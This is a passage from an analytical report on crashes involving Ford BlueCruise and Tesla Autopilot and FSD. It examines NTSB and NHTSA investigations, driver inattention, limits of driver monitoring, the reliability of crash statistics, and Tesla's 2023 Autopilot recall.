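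It is also hard to tell how much BlueCruise changed the San Antonio driver's behaviour, because drivers in ordinary cars look at maps too. In a simulator study of manual driving, Horrey and Wickens found that people who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took about two seconds to respond to a new hazard, and crashed more often than those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds. Investigators would need a record of how the San Antonio driver followed directions without BlueCruise to show that the system made him look away more.

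### Philadelphia: several causes at once

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman drove another Mach-E into two stopped cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had apparently broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed both men, one of whom was standing beside the cars while the other was getting out. The Ford was traveling at 72 mph in hands-free mode in a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

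From a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash, the NTSB estimated that the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, well above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A blood sample also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Its contribution is uncertain because investigators did not know when the hospital or police had taken that sample, and THC can remain in a frequent user's blood long after its effects wear off.

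According to the camera data, she looked toward the windshield throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. The NTSB concluded it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

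The NTSB treats this as intentional misuse and suggests that she held the phone there to avoid alerts. The car had warned her 26 seconds before the crash about looking away, which gives the suggestion some support. But people also hold phones at the top of the wheel in ordinary cars, to keep the road in their peripheral vision. The NTSB could not establish how familiar she was with BlueCruise, so it is unclear whether she knew about the camera's blind spot. For the same reason, its later statement that unfamiliarity played no part in either Ford crash seems too strong for the Philadelphia crash.

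The driver's drinking and speeding both began before she switched on BlueCruise. A witness estimated that the Ford passed her at 80 mph more than three miles before the crash, and the car logged about 77 mph just before BlueCruise took over. It also logged the driver's eyes as off the road at that point, but that entry may be unreliable because the program was meant to collect gaze data only while BlueCruise was running. BlueCruise held the car at 71 or 72 mph in the final seconds before the crash.

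Even a sober driver might have struggled to avoid the stopped cars at 71 mph. Because the road curved, they would have been visible for about five seconds at that speed, compared with almost eight at the 45 mph limit. A Hyundai ahead of the Ford swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers on both sides. Before it swerved, it may also have blocked the Ford driver's view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at 45 mph would probably have had time to begin avoiding the crash.

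The probable cause finding therefore includes the driver's impairment, probable phone use and overreliance on BlueCruise, with speeding as a contributing cause. Ford shares some responsibility for the speed. The car had a version of cruise control that could read speed-limit signs, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it. Even if the driver had used it, she could have set it to 20 mph over the limit, which would have let the car enter the work zone at 65 mph.

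### Why the Fords did not brake

Both drivers had left automatic emergency braking on, but it did not engage in either crash. Data from the Philadelphia car partly explain why. Its combined radar and camera system first detected the nearest stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact and gave the detection a confidence of zero, when braking requires five. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

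Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake under these conditions. Darkness, high speed and the movement of other vehicles make detection harder. The NTSB broadly agreed that the crashes were beyond what the technology could do at the time. Test organisations had given the Mach-E good marks for emergency braking, but their tests with a stopped car went no faster than about 50 mph.

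The federal braking standard due in the coming years would require some response from the car, although it does not specify how much speed the car must lose above 62 mph. In an NTSB example, a car begins braking 146 feet from a stationary vehicle, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. If the car were traveling at 74 mph, it would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study of past rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph. Such braking would therefore greatly reduce the risk to a driver who was not paying attention.

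In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterward. Investigators needed Ford's help to retrieve and decode the data in both cases. The NTSB said that without that help, they could not have determined even that BlueCruise was on.

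### What changes when a camera replaces torque sensing

A driver-facing camera gives investigators much better evidence than a steering record. The steering record from the Williston crash did not show where the driver was looking. In the San Antonio crash, the car recorded the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second.

Ford's camera was still an imperfect safeguard. The software classified both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds before the crashes, with medium to high confidence in San Antonio and high confidence in Philadelphia.

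Better software could close some of these gaps. Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top ratings:

- The car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. Ford's limit was five.
- It must also warn a driver whose shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds in any 30. Only a look at the road of at least two seconds resets the count.
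- It must detect a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

Under the three-second rule, the San Antonio driver's last alert would have come at least two seconds earlier, when the Honda was about 1,100 feet away. The effect of the cumulative rule is less certain. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but most of the glance that set off the first alert must have come before then. Counting only the time within those 30 seconds leaves a minimum of about 10 seconds, which is the European threshold. An alert might have come only just before the crash, or not at all if he had looked at the road for two seconds between glances away.

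The NTSB regards Ford's combination of steering and gaze monitoring as better than monitoring steering force alone, but in hands-free mode Ford's system checks only the driver's gaze. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, so he would have had to reach for it before steering around the Honda.

These crashes cannot show whether cameras make drivers more attentive overall, because the investigations do not cover cases in which an alert made a driver look up in time to avoid a crash.

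When it announced its findings, the NTSB (2026) called for federal performance standards for Level 2 safety features. It wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road. It also wants new cars to record whether a Level 2 system was on and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. It asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and tighten the speed settings. The requests to Ford cover only new vehicles, not existing Mach-Es.

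### When the first account is wrong

Early reports can wrongly blame a crash on misuse of automation. On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and caught fire. Two men died. A local constable said nobody had been in the driver's seat, and the crash became a widely repeated example of people trusting Autopilot to drive alone.

The NTSB found that a person was driving and that Autopilot was not in use. Home security video showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, and the car's data showed that someone had been pressing the accelerator hard just before the crash. The NTSB attributed the crash to excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and sedating antihistamines. The early story that Autopilot was in use with no one behind the wheel was plausible because responders did not find a body there.

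The first accounts of a 2026 crash in which a Tesla ran into a house in Texas also misled the public. The NTSB found that the accelerator had overridden the driver-assistance system. During such an override, the system may still be on while the driver's foot controls the speed, so saying that the car crashed with driver assistance engaged can be accurate but misleading. The crash can still count as a Level 2 crash in NHTSA's database.

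### The Key Largo verdict

An accelerator override was also central to the only one of these cases in which a jury divided the fault. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a junction, but the car went through at about 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet whose occupants were standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

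McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had thought the car would warn him and brake if something was in front of it. Most of the NTSB's investigations lack a driver's own explanation of what he expected the car to do. McGee's account points to a mistaken belief rather than a decision to risk a crash for the sake of his phone. But he gave it after the crash, when blaming misplaced trust was easier than admitting to recklessness, and he had not meant to look away for long.

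McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads where it was unsuitable. McGee kept partial control, managing the speed himself but relying on the car to steer and, for a few crucial seconds, to watch the road.

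In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to pursue an appeal.

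The percentages are a legal judgment about responsibility. They don't mean that Autopilot was a third of the physical cause, or that a better design would prevent a third of such crashes. The jury did reject the idea that a driver's misuse must relieve the manufacturer of all responsibility. In that respect, its view was close to the one the NTSB has held since its Williston investigation, that a design can contribute to a driver's inattention.

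### Why six out of six says little about frequency

Crash investigations are good at establishing the sequence of events. In San Antonio, investigators could place the car's movements, its alerts and the driver's gaze on one timeline, accurate to a fraction of a second. Investigations can also identify contributing causes with some confidence when the mechanism is clear, such as a cruise control that does not respond to stationary cars at high speed.

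Investigators start with crashes, which attentive drivers usually prevent. In a hypothetical example, drivers are inattentive 2 percent of the time. When the system fails, an inattentive driver misses the hazard half the time, and an attentive driver misses it once in a thousand times. About 91 percent of the resulting crashes would involve an inattentive driver. If drivers were inattentive 20 percent of the time instead, the figure would be 99 percent.

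The chance that all six crashes would involve an inattentive driver is about 57 percent at the lower rate of inattention and about 95 percent at the higher rate. Finding inattention in all six is therefore only weak evidence for a tenfold difference in how often drivers stop watching. The NTSB also chooses which crashes to investigate, so its cases are not a random sample even of crashes. NHTSA's later review of 956 reported Tesla crashes covers far more cases, but it also includes only crashes.

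A driver's motive is often just as hard to establish. NTSB investigators did not interview the driver who had been using the Level 2 system in any of the five fatal crashes. The three Tesla drivers died, the San Antonio driver declined through his lawyer, and investigators could not interview the Philadelphia driver. The investigators had to infer what the drivers believed from steering forces, glances, phones and brief statements to others.

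That evidence supports different conclusions about different drivers. The Mountain View driver's phone game is good evidence that he chose to stop supervising for at least part of the trip. The Philadelphia driver's phone use is probably evidence of the same choice, although alcohol may have affected it. The San Antonio driver was still trying to supervise while he followed directions, but he did it badly. In the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, nobody knows whether the driver decided to stop watching or only failed to see a truck.

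## NHTSA's review of 956 reported Tesla crashes

NHTSA's defect investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which a Tesla was allegedly on Autopilot. They had less information about most of these crashes than the NTSB had about the one in San Antonio, but they had enough crashes to look for patterns. The most serious pattern was that Teslas on Autopilot hit things their drivers had time to see.

The 956 crashes cannot all be counted as misuse, because the investigators set aside more than half of them and some of the rest provide little evidence of whether the driver was watching the road.

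### How the investigators sorted the crashes

NHTSA began the inquiry in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes. In June 2022 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (EA22002), a stage it must complete before it can seek a recall.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) divides the crashes into two batches. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators studied video from the cars' cameras, data logs and event data recorders, which save the last seconds before an impact. Tesla reported the other 510 under the Standing General Order between August 2022 and August 2023. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some. Where they had neither, they used Tesla's list of the material it held to decide how confident to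 be. NHTSA says the second batch led to similar conclusions. Those conclusions would have stronger support if the second review had been as detailed as the first.

| Category | Detailed review | Supplement | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of traction, for example on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
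| FSD Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: indeterminate | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The first three rows contain the 467 crashes that NHTSA analysed as relevant. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024) says that the other 489 lacked data, were another vehicle's fault, happened without Autopilot or were otherwise unrelated to the investigation. They also include the 75 FSD Beta crashes and the 37 marked "other" in the table. NHTSA has since opened separate investigations of FSD, including one of 3.2 million cars over crashes in poor visibility, as reported in Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

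All 13 fatal crashes among the 467 were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. NHTSA says foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The full set of 956 includes 16 other fatal crashes, but in seven of them Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on. The true number of misuse cases could be higher than investigators established, because some of the 131 indeterminate crashes may have involved misuse.

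The traction crashes are little evidence of whether drivers were paying attention. The car usually left its lane almost as soon as it lost grip, so even an attentive driver had little time to react. Using Autopilot on a slippery road was misuse because Tesla recommended against it, but a driver could do so while watching the road carefully.

Some crashes followed an accidental override, in which the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer while the cruise control kept the car moving. The detailed review included 55 such crashes, 43 of which happened less than five seconds after the override. NHTSA blames driver disengagement combined with Autopilot's design. But these drivers had at least touched the wheel, and some may have been watching the road while wrongly thinking that the car was still steering.

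### What happened before the frontal collisions

For 109 of the 143 frontal crashes in the detailed review, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In its closing summary, NHTSA concludes that an attentive driver would have had adequate time to avoid or soften the collision in all 211 frontal crashes. For many of those crashes this is a judgment, because nobody measured the time, and in the eight fastest cases a good driver might only have reduced the damage.

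Investigators could also establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. These groups must overlap, so at least 60 percent of the drivers neither braked nor steered until the last second, if at all.

These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged. Torque sensing doesn't detect where a driver looks, so drivers could stop watching the road without using a defeat device. Some may have used one, but that isn't needed to explain the crashes.

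This weakens explanations that blame misuse on unusually reckless people. Hanging a weight on the wheel takes preparation and a deliberate choice to trick the car's check for hands on the wheel, but a driver with one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other is only ignoring an instruction, and may do so for a few seconds without thinking of it as misuse.

### How Autopilot compared with other systems

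NHTSA asked twelve other manufacturers about their systems and tested some of their cars. It concluded that Tesla was an outlier because Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with broad freedom to use the system.

If a driver tried to adjust the car's path, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested paused lane centring and then resumed it automatically. Tesla drivers therefore had a small reason not to steer, because they had to switch Autosteer back on after each correction. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" for implying that the driver was not in control, whereas competitors tended to use words such as "assist" or "team".

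The comparison concerns design and doesn't show that drivers of other cars paid more attention. The two Ford crashes in 2024 happened under a system that monitored the driver's eyes. NHTSA says Tesla's automatic crash reporting doesn't fully explain the difference in crash reports between Tesla and its competitors, but doesn't estimate how much of the difference is left unexplained.

### From crashes to time spent inattentive

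Late braking is only a proxy for inattention, so the 82 percent is not necessarily the share of drivers who were inattentive. A driver may watch a stopped truck getting closer and wrongly trust the car to brake. Another may look straight at the truck and fail to register it. An alert driver may also start braking only in the last second if a hazard appears less than two seconds before impact. The measure can also miss inattention, since a driver who looks up from a phone and brakes a second and a half before impact does not count as late.

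The figure is also high partly because NHTSA, like the NTSB, looked only at crashes. Early braking often prevents a crash, so cases with early braking were less likely to be counted. NHTSA did not publish comparable figures for manually driven Teslas, which would have helped show how much Autopilot contributed.

The same selection problem affects any estimate of how much drivers neglect the road in general. Suppose that drivers are inattentive for a share f of their driving time, and that a crash is R times as likely in an inattentive hour as in an attentive one. The share of crashes that involve inattention, s, is then

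s = fR / (fR + 1 − f)

Solving for f gives

f = s / (s + R(1 − s))

For example, suppose drivers are inattentive for 100 of 600 hours and R is 20. Those 100 hours produce as many crashes as 2,000 attentive hours would. With the 500 attentive hours added, the total is equivalent to 2,500 attentive hours, so the inattentive hours account for 80 percent of the crashes but only 17 percent of the driving time.

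The next table gives the share of driving time spent inattentive for several invented values. The middle column uses 80 percent, which is close to NHTSA's figure for late braking, and the outer columns allow for error in that proxy.

| Crash risk when inattentive | If 60% of crashes involve inattention | If 80% do | If 95% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 times as high | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| 20 times as high | 7% | 17% | 49% |
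| 4 times as high | 27% | 50% | 83% |

Inattention was involved in 80 percent of crashes, but that figure doesn't show how often drivers are inattentive. They could be neglecting the road for three minutes in every hour, which would suggest that most people supervise the car most of the time, or for thirty, which would mean that supervision had largely broken down.

Crash files don't provide R, and its value depends on what counts as inattention. Counting every short glance at a screen lowers the average risk of an inattentive hour and raises the estimated time spent inattentive. R may also fall as the software improves and fewer lapses end in a crash. The formula doesn't show how inattention is spread among drivers. Seventeen percent could mean that everyone looks away for ten minutes an hour, or that one driver in six never watches the road. Researchers can measure how inattention is spread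 directly by filming drivers in their cars.

### Crashes that Tesla does not hear about

Tesla's own crash data have gaps. A car can transmit crash data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, so some of the most violent crashes may go unreported. According to NHTSA, Tesla receives data mostly for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or the mechanism that lifts the hood to protect a pedestrian. Air bags deployed in only 18 percent of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021, so Tesla may receive no data from many milder crashes.

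NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned about through its cars, but did not estimate their total number. These missing crashes make Tesla's crash rates look lower than they are. When Tesla compares its own cars with and without automation, some of this error should cancel out because both groups report the same way. The error matters more in comparisons with national statistics, which come from police reports.

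### Tesla's claim of fewer crashes per mile

The Next Web reports that in 2026 Tesla claimed on its safety page that drivers using FSD (Supervised) had one major collision per 5.3 million miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. This implied an eightfold advantage for FSD, which is not the Autopilot system that NHTSA reviewed.

Tesla's other figures suggest that much of this advantage has nothing to do with FSD. In February, Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gave Tesla's rate for manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, as roughly one major collision per 2.2 million miles. Manually driven Teslas with these features already went more than three times as far between major collisions as the supposed national average. Compared with those cars, FSD's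 advantage falls from eightfold to about 2.4-fold.

Part of the gap between Tesla's crash rate and the national average comes from counting different kinds of crashes. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal objected that Tesla compared its own air-bag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The federal data include many milder crashes, and federal data on air-bag crashes were available. Tesla says the tow-away data most closely match the severity of the collisions it tracks. Reuters found that Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three, according to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*. If that correction fully applies to Tesla's current claim, the eightfold advantage shrinks to less than threefold.

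The senators also pointed out that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. They criticised Tesla for counting a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from FSD during a bad manoeuvre six seconds before a crash, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving, which would lower FSD's crash rate and raise the manual rate.

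Road type matters because drivers use automation more on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. In Tesla's reports for July 2018 to March 2021, cars on Autopilot had a 43 percent lower crash rate than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of this was due to the roads. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. A separate study of 3,500 American drivers found about 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. If Autopilot had no effect on safety, the mix of roads alone would give it this fraction of the manual crash rate:

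(0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) / (0.30 + 0.70 × 2.01) ≈ 0.63

That is a 37 percent reduction without any contribution from the software. Goodall's full adjustment left Autopilot with a 10 percent advantage. He also estimated that adjusting for Tesla owners' ages would raise the company's reported crash rates by 11 percent when comparing them with the general public's.

The road adjustment is uncertain because Goodall had to guess which crashes in the national study matched Tesla's definition. He used those severe enough for a police report. In the same study, air-bag crashes were about as common per mile on freeways as elsewhere, so by that measure the mix of roads would explain none of the 43 percent. But the study recorded only about nine air-bag crashes, far too few to settle the question.

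With more recent figures, Tesla has partly answered the objection about roads. Its *Article 39*, a summary of evidence for regulators, reports that in 2025 cars on FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the class of road. Tesla's national averages for each kind of road are less convincing, because it had no directly comparable national figures and instead applied the ratio between highway and other crashes in its own manually driven cars to the whole country. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, built separate freeway and surface-street benchmarks from public data in four states.

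Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids the worst of these problems, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. They may prefer it in good weather or on familiar routes, and may take over when driving becomes difficult. Tesla's changes to its earlier reports also make its figures harder to trust. In January 2023 the company revised its past crash rates and combined manual driving with and without active safety features into one category. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that in 8 of 11 quarters the combined rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced. An average of the two could not be higher than both unless the underlying data also changed.

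The revision made Autopilot look better. Tesla's original figures for early 2021 gave Autopilot about half the crash rate of manual driving with active safety features. The revised figures gave it little more than a fifth of the rate for all manual driving. The new manual rate was almost identical to the old one for cars without active safety features, although Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive. Tesla said it had removed duplicate events, invalid mileage records and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. Goodall considers other possible explanations, including unusual definitions and missing crashes, but Tesla has not published the crash counts and mileages needed to tell which is correct.

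Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that Tesla's claims have so many holes that they support no useful conclusion. That is fair for the comparison with the average American driver, but the comparison among Teslas is weak evidence that a car on FSD with a human supervisor crashes less often than one with a human driver alone. It isn't evidence that the supervisor is watching, because better software can reduce crashes even while drivers pay less attention. Some of the reduction credited to FSD may also come from drivers who take over in time.

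### What the crash reports contain and conceal

According to Electrek's count in UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*, Tesla filed 264 crash reports under the Standing General Order in September 2026, the most in any month so far. That count puts the total since 2019 at 4,669, of which 69 are marked fatal. The record came even though a tow-away alone no longer triggers a Level 2 report. It does not show that the systems became more dangerous. Drivers were covering more than 20 million miles a day on FSD early in the year, manufacturers don't have to tell NHTSA how far their cars travel, and one crash can produce several reports.

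A public report gives the model, the month, the type of road, the speed before the crash and whether a Level 2 system was on. "Verified Engaged", a common entry in Tesla's reports, means the company's data confirm the system was active at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The driver may have taken over before the impact, and the recorded speed may have been measured earlier.

NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for the version of the automation software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. Markey and Blumenthal say that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds such details. NHTSA's lawyers can reject a claim, but the agency must keep the information secret until they decide. Without the software version, the public cannot tell whether a car was on Autopilot or FSD, and without the description, it often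 cannot tell what the driver was doing.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe cases from redacted reports that came to light in November. Two of the year's fatal crashes, in Florida and California, killed a total of six people. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* notes that the reports confirm a system was active in both crashes but don't establish that it caused either. The reports' timing is another weakness, since Tesla filed the Florida report as a five-day notice, but it appeared among the September filings, more than three months after the crash.

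The reports can be equally hard to interpret when the Tesla is not moving. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped on freeways in Arizona and Florida, and other vehicles hit them, killing both Tesla drivers. The reports show that a Level 2 system was active in each case. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* considers two explanations. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the car may have stopped because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill and didn't respond. Only a driver who chose to sleep would have deliberately stopped supervising the car, and the public reports don't show whether either driver did. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports its Level 2 crashes.

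## The 2023 Autopilot recall and later changes to driver monitoring

With its 2023 Autopilot recall, Tesla tried to change how drivers behave by changing software. It sent about two million cars an update that added checks, warnings and a penalty, and nearly all of them now have it. A change on that scale could have shown how much misuse stronger driver monitoring prevents, but public information covers Tesla's changes in much more detail than drivers' responses.

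### What Tesla conceded

The company's legal notice of the defect is Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). Tesla wrote that in certain circumstances the prominence and scope of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". "Controls" here means the warnings, checks and limits that are supposed to keep the driver supervising. Tesla named three kinds of misuse that could make a collision more likely:

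- The driver is not ready to intervene.
- The driver does not notice that Autosteer is off.
- The driver does not realise that Autosteer is running in conditions where it works less well.

Tesla estimated that all 2,031,220 recalled cars had the defect, and found nine warranty claims that might relate to it.

Tesla and NHTSA met several times between 16 October and 4 December 2023. On 5 December, Tesla decided on a recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, nevertheless described the agency's analysis as aligned with Tesla's conclusion. They agreed on the narrow point that the controls might be too weak in some circumstances. NHTSA went further and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

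A company may recall cars just to end an investigation, so the recall filing is poor evidence that Tesla thought misuse was common. But it puts on record that a car can have a safety defect because it does too little to prevent misuse by its driver.

### Five changes and the risks behind them

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy and the risk that each one addressed.

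| Change | Risk | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pull activation | The driver does not notice that Autosteer is off | If the driver turns the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, the cruise control also switches off and the car slows noticeably |
| Stricter checks near traffic controls | Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | The car demands more attention as it approaches a traffic control, such as a stop light |
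| Closer monitoring after activation | Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | The car checks the driver more closely in the first moments |
| One-week suspension | Drivers stop supervising during a trip | The driver loses Autopilot for a week after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Larger alerts | Drivers overlook the warnings | The text is bigger and higher on the centre screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

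Single-pull activation was the part of the recall update that drivers could switch off. It was off by default in cars already on the road, and owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on. NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving. The setting matters because accidental overrides accounted for 111 of the crashes in NHTSA's review. Owners who look for it probably understand the problem already, so the drivers most likely to be confused may be the least likely to turn it on.

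With closer monitoring after activation, an early warning might have made the Delray Beach driver look up in the few seconds he had Autosteer on. Stricter checks near traffic controls might have made no difference in that crash, because the truck was crossing from a farm's access road.

The recall also left drivers free to use Autopilot off the highway. Tesla's filing describes Autosteer, when used without a separate city-streets feature, as intended for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions. But Tesla's owner page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, says the remedy does not disable Autosteer. The NTSB had been asking since the Williston crash for limits on where the system works, but Tesla instead asked drivers to pay more attention in some of the places where it was not meant to be used.

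According to NHTSA, a driver gets a "strike" for letting an alert escalate or for needing frequent warnings, and three strikes lead to a forced shutdown. A one-week suspension of Autopilot therefore takes at least nine strikes where the threshold is three shutdowns, or fifteen where it is five. The penalty encourages drivers to answer alerts promptly, but it may not encourage them to watch the road between alerts.

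Alerts can regain the attention of a driver whose mind has wandered, and a suspension penalises drivers who deliberately read a phone. The remedy helps less when a driver wrongly believes that the car will stop for a crossing truck, because reminders to pay attention don't cover what the car may fail to detect. None of Tesla's five changes addressed Autosteer's resistance to steering corrections, which NHTSA had criticised.

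### Almost every car has the update

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had the remedy by the end of 2025. The share was already about 90 percent in the first quarterly report, which Tesla filed in May 2024, and only 1,858 cars were added to the count in the last three months of 2025. The next count will probably come in an annual report, because the January 2026 report was the eighth quarterly one and Tesla switched to annual reports after eight quarterly ones in a smaller 2023 recall (*Recall Annual Report 23V385*, 2026).

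The recall's 98.8 percent completion rate measures only how many cars received the software update. It doesn't show how many owners turned on single-pull activation, and the controls that cars received varied with their hardware.

The remedy could also change after installation. NHTSA noted in May 2024 that Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring after activation and the period over which it sampled the driver's behaviour. The agency did not say whether this made the check stricter or looser. A car that counts as remedied in 2026 may not monitor its driver the way Tesla proposed in 2023.

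### NHTSA's doubts about the remedy

NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 on 25 April 2024, the same day it closed the original investigation. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six followed a loss of traction, and five followed an accidental override, so all three crash patterns behind the recall were still occurring. The agency's opening summary lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes.

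The agency had also tested updated cars at its research centre in Ohio. With the cabin camera obscured, its testers could not identify any difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. The car depends largely on steering force when the camera can't see the driver, so the result suggests that the recall did not make the first warning come sooner in that situation. The finding doesn't show that the remedy had no effect, because the testers reported only on when warnings started, not on whether drivers noticed the larger alerts or feared a suspension. The finding also doesn't cover cars whose cameras had a clear view.

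The remedy has had little independent testing. Consumer Reports found soon after the update that its drivers could still use Autopilot with the cabin camera covered. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated the safeguards in both Autopilot and FSD poor, but it had tested software from before the recall. Neither organization measured how ordinary owners behaved with the new version.

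NHTSA also asked about two updates that Tesla had released outside the recall. One was meant to reduce crashes in which a car skids on a wet road, and the other to reduce high-speed collisions in turn-only lanes. Both dealt with problems that NHTSA had raised before the recall. If these updates corrected a safety defect, Tesla should arguably have made them part of a recall, which carries legal duties.

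Tesla's answers were due by 1 July 2024, and the company could ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. NHTSA does not appear to have published an outcome as of mid-October 2026, almost two and a half years after it opened the query.

### Why 20 crashes do not show that the recall failed

No driver monitoring could prevent every crash, so some crashes in updated cars were certain. To judge how well the recall remedy worked, NHTSA would need to know how many crashes would have happened without it.

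If the updated cars would have had 40 crashes at the old rate over the same Autopilot mileage, then 20 crashes would mean that the rate had halved. If they would have had 20, the remedy made no difference, and if they would have had ten, the rate doubled. Even in the first case, 20 crashes are too few to measure the reduction precisely, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 23 to 69 percent.

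Crash counts from before and after the recall are a poor measure of its effect. The later batch of crashes that NHTSA reviewed, covering roughly the year to August 2023, included 216 in the three relevant categories, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes after the recall came in about four and a half months, or between four and five a month, which is about three-quarters lower. But the later figure was preliminary, not every car had the update yet, and some crashes may not have been reported yet. Some owners may also have switched from Autopilot to FSD, which RQ24009 leaves out. NHTSA asked Tesla which cars had ever had FSD, including on a free trial. If inattentive drivers switched to FSD and stayed inattentive, crashes on Autopilot would fall without anyone paying more attention.

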